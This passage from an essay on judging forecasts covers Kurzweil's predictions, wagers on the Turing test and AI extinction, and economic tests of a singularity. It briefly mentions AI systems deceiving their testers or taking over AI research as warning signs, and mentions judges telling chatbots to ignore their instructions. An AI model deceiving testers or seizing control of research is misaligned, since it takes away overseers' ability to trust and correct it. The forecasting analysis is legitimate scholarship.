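Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marks this correct because people carried phones in their pockets and clipped music players to their sleeves, and he cites a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. But a phone in a pocket is not embedded in the jacket in any ordinary sense. Some of his other examples, such as health monitors woven into underwear, fit the prediction better but were not common.

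He also predicted that three-dimensional chips, which have several layers of circuits, would be "commonly used". In January 2010 he defended this by saying that "many if not most" chips were already three-dimensional. By October he was claiming only that most chips made for image sensors and microscopic mechanical devices were. Rennie called them a niche product in IEEE Spectrum and cited a forecast that even in 2015 they would make up about 25% of the memory market and 6% of the rest. Kurzweil quotes a similar 6% forecast in his defence, so the two men seem to have disagreed more about what "commonly" means than about the market.

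Kurzweil also predicted that people would commonly use translating telephones "for many language pairs". He calls this essentially correct because translation apps reached smartphones in the second half of 2009, and one of them, Jibbigo, later topped the Japanese app chart within days of its launch there. But in 2009 Jibbigo translated only between Spanish and English. He cites the same app in rating a separate prediction fully correct, that hearing people would commonly use machines that translate speech. Luu graded an earlier version of the translating telephone prediction as a failure and thought that such translations still worked poorly in 2022.

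A number, such as "at least 20% of American adults every month", would have settled these arguments.

Kurzweil is sometimes right that his critics have read him too strictly. He wrote that displays built into eyeglasses "are also used", which requires only that some people use them, and some soldiers did. But so weak a claim was hardly a prediction, because pilots already had head-mounted displays in 1999, as Luu notes.

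### Dividing sentences into predictions

Kurzweil expected "intelligent roads" by 2009, mainly for long journeys. A car would lock on to sensors in the highway, and the driver could relax. He added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. He graded the whole passage as one prediction and marked it wrong and "about ten years off". Armstrong listed the remark about local roads as a separate prediction. One volunteer, commenting on Armstrong's results, reported marking the intelligent roads false and the conventional ones true. By that marking, splitting the passage raised Kurzweil's score from zero out of one to one out of two, because he got a point for predicting that local roads would stay mostly the same.

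Kurzweil's way of dividing passages into predictions sometimes raises his score. He counts "which also serves as her phone", a fragment of a passage about a translating computer, as a separate correct prediction. Luu, by contrast, failed a compound statement if any part of it was false. The statement that people would use computers "the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books" counted as one failure, because Luu thought only the last part was true. Someone who split it into four predictions would have scored it 25%.

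Splitting a prediction into separate statements can also lower a forecaster's score. In 2020, five of Kurzweil's statements about 2019 received the worst mark from every volunteer who rated them. One was about three-dimensional images in phone calls and another about virtual reality that people could touch. The other three were closely related to these, so Kurzweil lost five points for what was largely one mistaken idea. A commenter on Armstrong's 2013 results gave the extreme example of a forecaster who predicts computer speed for each of a thousand successive minutes. Almost all of these predictions would succeed or fail together, so we would learn little more about the forecaster from them than from one prediction.

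### Credit for arriving late

Kurzweil predicted that the fastest supercomputers of 2009 would perform 20 quadrillion calculations a second, his estimate of the capacity of a human brain. IBM's Sequoia reached that speed in 2012. Kurzweil calls the prediction essentially correct, while a critic he quotes called it "wildly, laughably wrong". Both had a point, since Sequoia was only three years late, but in late 2010 the fastest computer had only about an eighth of the predicted speed.

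Kurzweil defends predictions that miss their dates by saying that they were for decades, not single years, and that his opponents thought he was wrong by decades or centuries. He says that if a computer passes the Turing test in 2033, he will lose his bet but his vision of the future will have been essentially correct. He also accuses critics of singling out his failures. One of them listed three accurate predictions and five false ones and ignored nearly all the rest.

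The complaint about selection is fair against Anissimov's list of seven, but Armstrong's volunteers had the full set of predictions. The defence that some predictions come true late is partly fair. A machine that passed the Turing test in 2033 would be strong evidence for Kurzweil's view over the view that it would take centuries. But his law is supposed to make timing predictable, and he says he began to study trends because most inventions fail through bad timing, so he can hardly treat timing as a detail. Rennie points out that anyone who had started a business expecting self-driving cars or widespread speech translation by 2009 could have been in trouble.

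The 30% rule that Fye and colleagues used is a reasonable compromise. A ten-year prediction for 2009 would have until 2012 to come true, which is just long enough for the supercomputer prediction to count as correct. Kurzweil's half-joking prediction that a company in the north-west of the United States would be worth a trillion dollars would still count as wrong. He had Microsoft in mind and marked the prediction wrong in 2010, and Microsoft didn't pass a trillion dollars until 2019.

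Some predictions that Kurzweil expected to come true shortly after 2009 did not. One was that most purchases of books, music, videos and games would involve no physical object. As evidence, he noted that Amazon was selling twice as many e-books as hardcovers, but this comparison leaves out paperbacks. He was right about music, films and games, but readers still buy more printed books than e-books.

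For the predictions about 2019, made twenty years ahead, the 30% rule allows six more years, so that period has also ended. Some of the late successes involve software that handles speech, images and language:

- Blind people can now buy glasses that describe their surroundings aloud.
- People can hold a spoken conversation with an AI assistant and choose its personality, although most still use keyboards for much of their work.
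- Many people now put questions to a simulated conversational partner, as he expected, though it is unclear whether this is true of most inquiries.

The predictions that clearly failed are more often about physical things. Carbon nanotube chips have not replaced silicon ones, data centres still use spinning hard disks, and nobody sells virtual reality with a fully convincing sense of touch. People still use paper and cables, and life expectancy is far below the hundred years Kurzweil predicted for 2019. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but they rely on their own sensors instead of intelligent roads. They also started on city streets, where he had expected conventional driving to last longest.

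Kurzweil predicted that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely by 2019. Both predictions were probably true for a while in 2020, but because of the pandemic rather than for the reasons he expected, and then stopped being true.

Armstrong suggested grading the 2019 predictions again in 2029, to see whether Kurzweil is ten years too early, and in 2039, to see whether he expects everything to happen twice as fast as it does. The second kind of error would matter more for his longer forecasts. Correcting for it would move the Turing test from 2029 to 2059, counting from 1999, and the singularity from 2045 to 2085, counting from 2005.

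### How surprising each prediction was

Like Heinlein, Kurzweil got credit for some easy predictions. The volunteers' highest-rated prediction for 2019 was that the human underclass would still be an issue. The second-highest was that people would protect their privacy with strong encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did. Armstrong defends both as less obvious in 1999 than they seem now. His defence is more convincing for the privacy prediction, because the underclass prediction mostly required an existing problem to continue.

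Rennie's main criticism in IEEE Spectrum is that Kurzweil's clearest successes were often unoriginal and that many of his other predictions have so many loopholes that they are almost unfalsifiable. In February 2005, for example, Kurzweil said that computers would "disappear" by 2010. Taken literally, this was false. If it meant that phones and other small devices would do the work of computers, it was already coming true when he said it, since people could buy a BlackBerry or Palm phone in 2002.

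Rennie is less persuasive about the internet. In 1990 Kurzweil predicted that portable computers would give people access to international networks of libraries and databases. Rennie replies that in 1987 the French were already using almost three million Minitel terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers. But he also quotes a newspaper article from that year saying the vision of an electronic society had "proved illusory" in the United States. If informed people doubted it, Kurzweil deserves some credit for being confident, even though the idea was not his.

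The likelihood ratio shows how much difficulty matters. If Kurzweil gives 90% to an easy prediction that ordinary informed people give 80%, and it comes true, the ratio in his favour is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. If he gives 90% to a bold prediction that they give 10%, the ratio is 9 to 1 in his favour when it comes true and 9 to 1 in theirs when it fails. He would therefore need about nineteen independent easy successes to make up for one bold failure. That record would give him a hit rate of 95% but almost no advantage over them.

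Nobody can do this calculation for Kurzweil's actual predictions, because he gave no probabilities and nobody recorded what others expected. Armstrong says that even 30% is much better than chance, since these were not yes-or-no questions. That is probably true if chance means choosing statements about the future at random, but that baseline is too easy to beat, since anyone can make obvious predictions, such as that the earth will keep circling the sun.

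A useful baseline would need a list of statements agreed on in advance, with the same people or rules giving probabilities for all of them. One simple rule is to assume that nothing changes except the price and speed of computers, which follow their recent trend. Ordinary readers could also give probabilities. One commenter on Armstrong's results remembered reading the book in high school when it came out and noting in the margins whether each prediction seemed right. Those notes, if they still exist, would be a small baseline, but they would understate Kurzweil's contribution because it is easier to agree or disagree with an idea than to think of it.

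### From cheaper computers to a singularity

Kurzweil's hardware forecasts should be his strongest, and those for 2009 were fairly accurate. He predicted that a $1,000 computer would perform a trillion calculations a second in 2009. By then, a $500 graphics card came close in theoretical peak performance, though Luu considers that a poor measure of real performance. For 2019, Kurzweil predicted 20 quadrillion calculations a second for $4,000 in 1999 dollars. That is 5,000 times as much computing per dollar as he predicted for 2009, which would require doubling about every ten months.

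Kurzweil's prediction for 2019 did not come true. A $1,000 graphics card that year performed about 13 trillion ordinary calculations a second, or about 100 trillion of the less precise kind that neural networks use. After adjusting for inflation, this was between 30 and 250 times too slow. Computing became much cheaper, but the growth was far slower than his accelerating curve required. He had looked at the shape of the curve without examining what was producing it. Luu says that engineers already expected trouble in the late 1990s, and that even undergraduates learned about it.

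An accurate hardware forecast would not explain how the software would be developed. By Kurzweil's estimate, a supercomputer matched the brain's capacity in 2012, but nobody had a program that made it think like a person. He had allowed for a delay, expecting the hardware in 2009 and a human-level machine only in 2029. In 2010, according to Rennie, researchers objected that nobody had more than the faintest idea how to build such a machine. Given the AI systems of 2026, the 2029 date looks much better than it did then, and better than most of his predictions about gadgets. But he expected researchers to build the machine by reverse engineering the brain, whereas the leading systems learned mainly from huge amounts of text and other data. The date may therefore turn out to be right even though part of his reasoning was wrong.

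Kurzweil's predictions about medicine show that better information technology may not transform the world as expected. He notes that the cost of reading DNA had been halving every year. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to life expectancy every year, so that people's remaining lifespans would stop shrinking. He said the gain was already almost half a year per year, but Luu puts it at 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Reading DNA did become cheap, but life expectancy did not rise as Kurzweil predicted, and by 2016 he had moved the date to 2029.

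*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, which uses Kurzweil's book as one of five case studies, concludes that models do better than expert judgement. But Armstrong points out that choosing a model for an unprecedented event also requires judgement. Kurzweil chose to apply one law to computers, medicine and the growth of intelligence.

People who expect a singularity and people who don't can both expect computers to keep getting cheaper. If both groups give this a 95% chance, the likelihood ratio is 1 when it happens, so another decade of cheaper computers should not change anyone's mind about a singularity in 2045. Evidence that could change minds would have to be about what happens after machines match people, such as whether they speed up research.

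## Bets on machine intelligence and on the end of the world

Kurzweil's graders argued about the word "common" because nobody had made him define it in advance. People who bet against a forecaster have a reason to demand definitions, because the two sides must agree on terms and a judge, and the loser pays. Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly set up the Long Bets Foundation on this principle. As Wired explained in 2002, a public register of wagers would also preserve the failed predictions that people usually forget.

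A bet reveals less about someone's probability estimate than a stated forecast does. Someone who risks $10 to win $10 presumably thinks the chance of winning is above 50%, but might put it at 51% or 99%. Someone who risks $90 to win $10 must think the chance is above 90%. These limits hold only if the bettor cares mainly about the money.

### A Turing test with detailed rules

In the foundation's first wager, *Bet 1*, Mitchell Kapor and Ray Kurzweil (2002) staked $20,000 on Kapor's prediction that no machine would have passed the Turing test by 2029. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to Kurzweil's foundation if Kurzweil does.

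"By 2029" is ambiguous, but the rules in Kurzweil (2002), *A wager on the Turing test*, set the deadline at the end of that year. A committee of three runs the test. Kapor and Kurzweil each take a seat or send someone, and the two members choose a third. The committee then picks three judges and three human "foils", who compete with the machine to seem human and whom the judges must not know. Each judge interviews all four candidates by text for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all. The machine has to meet two conditions:

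- At least two of the three judges call it human.
- The judges rank the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the machine's median rank equals or beats that of at least two foils.

These rules are far more precise than anything in Kurzweil's books, but they do not specify how many of a session's three or more trials the machine must pass. Suppose a machine imitates people so well that the judges rank the candidates at random, and each judge calls only the lowest-ranked candidate a machine. The machine always passes if its median rank is 3 or 4, which happens half the time, and it passes with a median rank of 2 in another sixteenth of cases. Its chance of passing a single trial is therefore 9/16, or 56%. Over three trials, its chance of success is 92% if it needs one pass, 59% if it needs two and 18% if it needs all three. A perfect imitator could easily lose the bet under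 the strictest reading, so the committee has to decide how many passes are required before the test begins.

People have already claimed passes of the Turing test that would not count. After one such claim in 2014, for a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, Kurzweil posted a transcript to show how poorly the chatbot performed and said he expected a long period of dubious claims, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014).

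The later evidence is much better. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had people chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at once and then say which was the person. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real human 73% of the time. The final version, Jones and Bergen (2026), *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, adds a study with fifteen-minute chats, in which people chose the newer GPT-5 59% of the time. Both protocols are much easier for a machine than the wager's:

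| | Kapor and Kurzweil's rules | Five-minute studies | Fifteen-minute study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for questions | 2 hours per candidate | 5 minutes for both candidates | 15 minutes for both candidates |
| Humans competing with the machine | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Participants | 3 judges whom the committee selects | 284 students and online workers | 205 online workers |
| What counts as a pass | Both conditions above | Judges do no better than guessing | Judges do no better than guessing |

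The instructions to the machine mattered even more than the time limit. GPT-4.5 reached 73% when prompted to act like an introverted young person who uses slang. When the prompt contained only some background information and the instruction to convince the judge in a Turing test that it was human, its rate fell to 36%. That was not significantly better than ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, which people took for the human 23% of the time.

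The effect of longer chats is less clear, because GPT-4.5 was no longer available for the second study. Meta's LLaMa-3.1 took part in both with the same kind of prompt, and its rate among online workers fell from 65% to 56%, a drop that could be chance. Nobody in these studies talked to a machine for two hours. Most judges also asked easy questions, making small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and testing knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most accurate judges typed nonsense or told the machine to ignore its instructions, and an expert judge with two hours could try many such tricks.

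The choice of judge can by itself decide the result. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed judges pairs of written answers to questions about short stories, one by a person and one by a machine. On a scale where 0 means guessing, people scored 0.77 at picking out GPT-5's answer and 0.27 at picking out the human one. GPT-5 scored about 2 on both tasks. A simple statistical model that used features such as typos and punctuation was right about 93% of the time, so the answers were easy to tell apart from clues that people mostly missed. The wager's rules bar judges whose intelligence a machine has enhanced, even externally, which excludes the kind of judge that is best at this task.

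A harder test could use judges who know the person being imitated. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system from ten years of one author's messages and tested it on the author's friends and colleagues. These judges picked the real author over the system in 13 of 20 rounds, which is not enough to distinguish their performance from guessing.

None of these studies settles the bet, but they make a win for Kurzweil look likely. In September 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance of that at 85% (*Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, 2020).

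It has become less clear what a win would mean. Kurzweil's rules say the test determines human-level intelligence, but Benjamin Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that it increasingly measures "humanlikeness". Not knowing something was one of the better clues that a candidate was human. A machine that has learned to make typos and plead ignorance might therefore pass, while one that seems too clever might fail, even if it can design better machines and so matters far more to the question of a singularity.

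### Paying the pessimist first

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan, whose predictions Luu scored at 100%, announced a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who fears that AI will kill everyone (Caplan 2017). Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once. If AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky will owe Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation.

An ordinary bet would have been useless to Yudkowsky, because he could not collect or spend his winnings after human extinction. So Caplan had to pay first, which let Yudkowsky spend the money while the world still existed. That means nobody can hold the stakes, and Caplan has to trust Yudkowsky or his heirs to pay in 2030.

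Caplan reproduces the terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, and they show how much two people must settle to bet even on the end of the world. Caplan wins if biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", or if someone deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world. Yudkowsky says his real concern is what happens to the resources of the wider universe. If an AI seized all of those resources and left a few thousand people alive, it would confirm much of his fear, but he would still owe $200.

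What does the bet imply about Yudkowsky's beliefs? Suppose he thinks extinction has probability p and regards a dollar in 2017 as worth (1 + r)^13 dollars in 2030, if he is alive to spend them. He gains by taking the bet if $100 now is worth more to him than a 1 − p chance of owing $200 later:

100 × (1 + r)^13 > 200 × (1 − p), or p > 1 − (1 + r)^13 / 2

If the annual rate of return r is zero, the chance of extinction p has to be above 50% for him to expect a profit. If r is 2%, p has to be above 35%, and if r is 4%, above 17%. At about 5.5%, money doubles in thirteen years, so he would break even with no chance of extinction at all.

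But this calculation assumes that Yudkowsky can't borrow elsewhere. A bank loan would also give him money now that he repays only if the world survives. If a bank would lend to him on similar terms at 3% above inflation, he should prefer the bank to Caplan however likely he thinks extinction is. If his only alternative is a credit card at 15%, he should prefer Caplan even if he thinks extinction is impossible. Either way, his choice depends on the interest rates and not on p. Caplan similarly calls the wager "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%".

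Yudkowsky had another motive. He asked Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky was trying to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning abilities" to keep the world from ending. This was presumably a joke, but a joke may be enough reason to bet when only $100 is at stake.

A shorter bet is more informative. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports paying $250 to Greg Colburn, who will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by the same date in 2030. Doubling in under four years means an interest rate of at least 19% a year, and few people with good credit would pay that for a loan. Someone who can't borrow elsewhere and discounts future money at 2% a year would accept these terms only if they put the probability of extinction by then at about 46% or more. But the stake is only $250, and Colburn may have wanted to make a public point.

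Caplan adds that he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the last years, as he thinks they would if they took their view seriously. This is a reasonable challenge to someone who is almost certain of extinction by 2030. It is much weaker against someone who puts it at 20%, who would have an 80% chance of facing the debts. Most lenders also want monthly payments, which leave less to spend before the end than Caplan's single repayment in 2030 does. (What interest rates across the whole economy imply is a separate question.)

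### Looking for a question that separates two theories

Yudkowsky has a different disagreement with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Both think AI could become extremely powerful and dangerous, but Christiano expects it to transform the economy fairly gradually first, while Yudkowsky expects a more sudden change. In late 2021 they looked for a question on which their theories led to different predictions.

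Yudkowsky suggested several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within some four-year period before the world ended, or someone spending $10 trillion to train a single AI model. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but thought spending on that scale would come only after the world had faced the main danger from AI. They also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely. Christiano writes in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) that they found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days".

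Christiano and Yudkowsky settled for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six problems worth 42 points in total. Christiano gave an 8% chance that, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold. Yudkowsky gave 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would be able to solve the hardest problem, usually the sixth.

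Christiano then wrote down beforehand what each result should change, which few forecasters do. Yudkowsky's forecast made a gold medal twice as probable as Christiano's did, so a gold would earn Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit, a likelihood ratio of 2. No gold medal would favour Christiano by a ratio of only 0.92/0.84, or 1.1. Christiano expected that a gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to about 50%. But he warned that the bet mainly tested his intuition about a field in which he had never worked. It would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in areas where many people compete, because few had invested in proving theorems by machine.

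Even this narrow question needed clarification. Christiano told traders on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet, that he would concede the bet regardless of whether the AI worked in ordinary or formal mathematical language. The deadline also had to be addressed on that market, because his and Yudkowsky's earlier remarks about "the end of 2025" conflicted with a deadline set by that summer's contest.

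In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached the gold-medal standard, though only Google had entered officially and had its result certified, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Both systems scored 35 points, solving the first five problems but not the sixth, according to Willison's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025). Christiano conceded the bet.

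Yudkowsky won because his forecast was less wrong than Christiano's, but he too had thought a gold medal unlikely. His Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.71, against 0.85 for Christiano and 0.25 for anyone who had said 50%. The likelihood ratio of 2 is also modest, and some readers of Christiano's post thought even that too large, since both men had spent only a little time on the question. The result also depends on luck with the problems. One reader who had served on the jury of a similar contest pointed out that in 2015 the five easiest problems were all of kinds that might suit a specialised program, which could have scored 35 points without coming close to solving the sixth.

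The result is good evidence that AI was improving faster than Christiano had expected in 2021, but much weaker evidence that progress is sudden. The research group Epoch AI argued that people learned little from the medal, because Google had announced in May 2025 that its Deep Think system had solved a medium-hard problem from the American olympiad. Someone following the systems month by month would have seen fairly steady progress toward gold. Progress can be both fast and gradual, but because Christiano had expected AI to come later and more smoothly than Yudkowsky did, it was easy to assume that if he was wrong about speed, he was also wrong about smoothness.

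Two theories can imply very different things about the last year before a singularity but nearly the same probabilities for every earlier year, so bets about those earlier years will not separate them. Economic growth would be a better test of Christiano's theory than a mathematics contest, because he expects growth to accelerate well before the singularity. But he noticed that Yudkowsky could hardly win a bet on growth before 2045 unless the world ended. He therefore proposed paying Yudkowsky early if, for example, the economy grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. He called this "kind of unsatisfying", since the payment would come just before the end of the world and on rather arbitrary conditions.

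### Why nobody can score a correct forecast of extinction

The problem of collecting on a bet that the world will end is older than the argument about AI. Econlib (2010) cited a prediction on the Long Bets site that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would destroy the earth within ten years, and noted that winning that bet would mean nothing. Caplan said he would have given Yudkowsky the same odds on the end of the world from any cause, because Yudkowsky could not collect his winnings if the world ended.

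Paying the pessimist first solves the problem of how to settle a bet on extinction, but forecasts of extinction are still hard to score. The Brier score, where lower is better, normally rewards honesty because a forecaster who announces too low a probability gets a worse score when the event happens. After extinction, nobody is left to calculate that score. A forecaster who announces a probability p scores p² if humanity survives and gets no score otherwise, so the best announcement is zero, whatever the forecaster believes. If humanity survives, someone who honestly says 30% scores 0.09, which is worse than the perfect score of 0 for someone who says 0%.

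Survivors can still learn something about forecasts of extinction. If humanity reaches 2030, that will favour a 5% forecast of extinction by then over a 90% one by 9.5 to 1, but over a 20% one by only 1.2 to 1. Survival can therefore discredit forecasts that extinction by a given date was nearly certain, but it is only weak evidence against forecasts of a serious risk, and it can never count against forecasts that dismissed the risk.

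One way round this is to bet on any drastic change, good or bad. In Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if Caplan finds it plausible that at least one of a list of dramatic changes, such as an enormous rise in world output, has happened in some year by the end of 2044. Caplan judges whether he has lost, but he only has to find the change plausible, which helps Karnofsky. If the change is good, both men can see it and settle the bet.

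Another way to evaluate these forecasts is to score warning signs, such as AI systems that deceive their testers or take over most AI research. This works well for theories in which the danger builds over several years, and worst for theories like Yudkowsky's, in which the decisive change may come with little warning.

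## Economic data as a test of whether a singularity is near

Some warning signs of a singularity should appear in ordinary economic statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus, a Nobel prize-winning economist at Yale, worked out which statistics would have to change before information technology could produce runaway growth, and checked whether they were changing. He concluded that a singularity was not near. Nordhaus tested the mechanism behind accelerating growth, whereas the people who refitted the population equation of 1960 tested only the shape of a curve. His article appeared almost two years before the release of ChatGPT, so the figures for 2025 and 2026 provide a new test.

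### How easily capital replaces labour

Nordhaus's model depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can replace one input with another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 1.25% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 1.25. A standard formula shows why this number matters:

Y = [a(AK)^b + (1 − a)L^b]^(1/b), where b = 1 − 1/s

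Here Y is output, K is capital such as computers, A is how effective each unit of capital is, L is labour, a is a constant and s is the elasticity. (When s is exactly 1, the formula becomes Y = (AK)^a × L^(1 − a).) Suppose that capital starts with 30% of all income, the number of workers stays the same, and effective capital, AK, grows enormously:

| Elasticity | Output after a thousandfold rise in AK | Output after a millionfold rise | Capital's share of income after a millionfold rise |
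|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 1.4 times | almost 0% |
| 1 | 8 times | 63 times | 30% |
| 1.25 | 24 times | about 4,800 times | 87% |

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 0.5, labour is a bottleneck. A hospital with unlimited computers still needs nurses, so adding capital eventually stops raising output, and nearly all income goes to workers. If the elasticity is above 1, capital can increasingly replace labour, and people can invest the extra output in still more capital.

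Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes a typical simulation in which Nordhaus used an elasticity of 1.25 and let technology make capital 10% more effective each year. Capital's share of income slowly rose and economic growth accelerated, although the rate of innovation never changed. Unlike population in the 1960 equation, output in this model never becomes infinite at a particular date, so an evaluator has to choose what growth rate counts as a singularity.

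Nordhaus also looked at consumer spending. If people spend a shrinking share of their income on the goods that technology makes cheaper, services that improve slowly, such as nursing, come to dominate the economy and hold back its growth. He found no sign that consumers were shifting their spending towards information goods strongly enough to prevent this.

### The six tests and their dates

On the production side, Nordhaus derived six predictions from the model and compared them with American data:

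| Prediction | What Nordhaus found | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing | None |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | It was rising slowly | After 2100 |
| Prices of capital goods fall faster and faster | No acceleration | None |
| Capital grows relative to output | No rise | None |
| Information technology becomes a larger share of capital | It was rising slowly | After 2100 |
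| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing | None |

Overcoming Bias points out that four of the six trends had the wrong sign. The other two were so slow that *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises the result as no singularity before 2100.

The four failures are good evidence that runaway growth had not begun when Nordhaus wrote. The evidence for the date of 2100 is much weaker, because the date comes from extending slow trends that people who predict a singularity expect to speed up. In the formula above, the ratio of capital's income to labour's rises with (AK)^b, so capital's share could climb quickly if AI suddenly made capital far more effective. The elasticity can also change. Past data show how well spreadsheets and industrial robots replaced workers, but a machine that could do everything an accountant does would replace accountants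 much more easily than a spreadsheet can.

### What has changed since

Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, November 2026). This is faster than the roughly 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, so the slowdown that Nordhaus saw has ended. But it is close to the average since 1947 and at the low end of the range for the past two years, so productivity growth is not showing the year-to-year rise that the model requires.

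The whole economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the same quarter. Axios (November 2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reported that the construction of AI infrastructure was partly responsible for an upward revision to this figure. Such spending counts as output when it occurs, whether or not the data centres ever make anyone more productive.

Labour's share of income has fallen, as predicted. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, December 2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and that 2026 may be the first year below half since records began in 1929. But the decline began long before AI could do office work, and economists also blame weaker unions, foreign competition and the market power of large companies. The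 share was about 58% in 1970, and at its average rate of decline since then, it would take more than three hundred years to reach zero.

Wages help distinguish these explanations. In Nordhaus's model, workers receive a smaller share of income but their wages grow ever faster, because each worker has more and better equipment. If productivity rose by 2.1% in a year when labour's share fell, hourly pay probably rose by less than 2.1% after inflation. A falling share with slow wage growth is at least as consistent with workers losing bargaining power as with an approaching singularity.

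Investment in computing has changed most. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. Nordhaus's test, however, concerns information technology's share of the whole capital stock. AI chips last only a few years, while buildings and roads last for decades, so the stock of computing equipment grows more slowly than the spending suggests.

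Heavy investment also shows what companies expect, and they may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter infer from the spending on AI an implicit forecast of long-term growth of about 7% a year, with substantial risk. Investors in British railways in the 1840s and in telecommunications in the 1990s were right that the technology mattered, but many of them lost their money.

### Why interest rates should rise before a singularity

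People who lend money for decades also make an implicit forecast. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) should be high if investors expect AI either to cause explosive growth or to kill everyone. They define explosive growth as more than 30% a year. Their starting point is a standard rule:

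r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how heavily people discount the future, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ is how willing they are to move consumption from one year to another.

The rule follows from a household's decision about whether to lend a little more. Economists usually assume that the value of an extra unit of consumption is C^(−1/σ), where C is what the household already consumes, so extra money is worth less to richer people. If consumption grows at rate g, an extra unit next year is worth e^(−g/σ) times as much as one today, and impatience reduces that by a further factor of e^(−ρ). A loan of one unit pays back e^r. The household is content with its lending when the repayment is worth exactly what it gave up:

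e^r × e^(−ρ) × e^(−g/σ) = 1

Taking logarithms gives the rule r = ρ + g/σ. If humanity also has a yearly risk δ of extinction, the repayment is useful only if people survive, which adds a factor of e^(−δ) and changes the rule to r = ρ + δ + g/σ. People who expect to become very rich, or to die before they are repaid, have little reason to save, so borrowers must offer higher rates to persuade them to lend.

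With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Investors would seldom be certain about future growth, however. Suppose they see a 20% chance that growth will jump from 2% to 30% halfway through a ten-year loan. Each dollar repaid is then worth 18 cents today if growth jumps and 74 cents if it does not, or 63 cents on average. To compensate, lenders would need an interest rate of 4.6%. If the 20% chance is of extinction instead, the average falls to 59 cents and the rate rises to 5.2%.

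Investors would demand similarly high interest rates whether they expected to become very rich or to die, because a repayment would be worth little to them in the first case and nothing in the second. An observer therefore can't tell from a high interest rate which outcome investors expect.

### The evidence from bonds

Chow and colleagues tested the rule with inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, so their yields measure real rates directly. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the next ten years. They also compared changes in real rates with changes in professional growth forecasts, using data from up to 89 countries. On average, when expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point.

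At that ratio, an increase in expected growth from 2% to 30% would still add about 15 points to interest rates. But no country in the data had expected growth close to 30%, and expected growth explained only 1% to 27% of the variation in rates, depending on the comparison. Other influences on rates can therefore easily hide the effect of a small change in beliefs about AI.

The evidence about extinction is less direct. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both findings support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but a person with Huntington's disease can still leave savings to relatives, which would be impossible if humanity went extinct.

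In a blog post of January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish had calculated how much different beliefs about AI should add to the 30-year real rate. They assumed a 15% chance that the AI would cause extinction and an 85% chance that it would raise growth to 30%:

| Chance of such an AI | Addition to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
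| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The actual rate in the United States at the end of 2022 was 1.6%, below the 2.8% that their model gives even with no chance of such an AI. They concluded that investors thought explosive growth or extinction within ten years was very unlikely. The low rate has been a good forecast of economic growth so far, but it did not indicate how quickly AI would improve.

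### Where rates stand now

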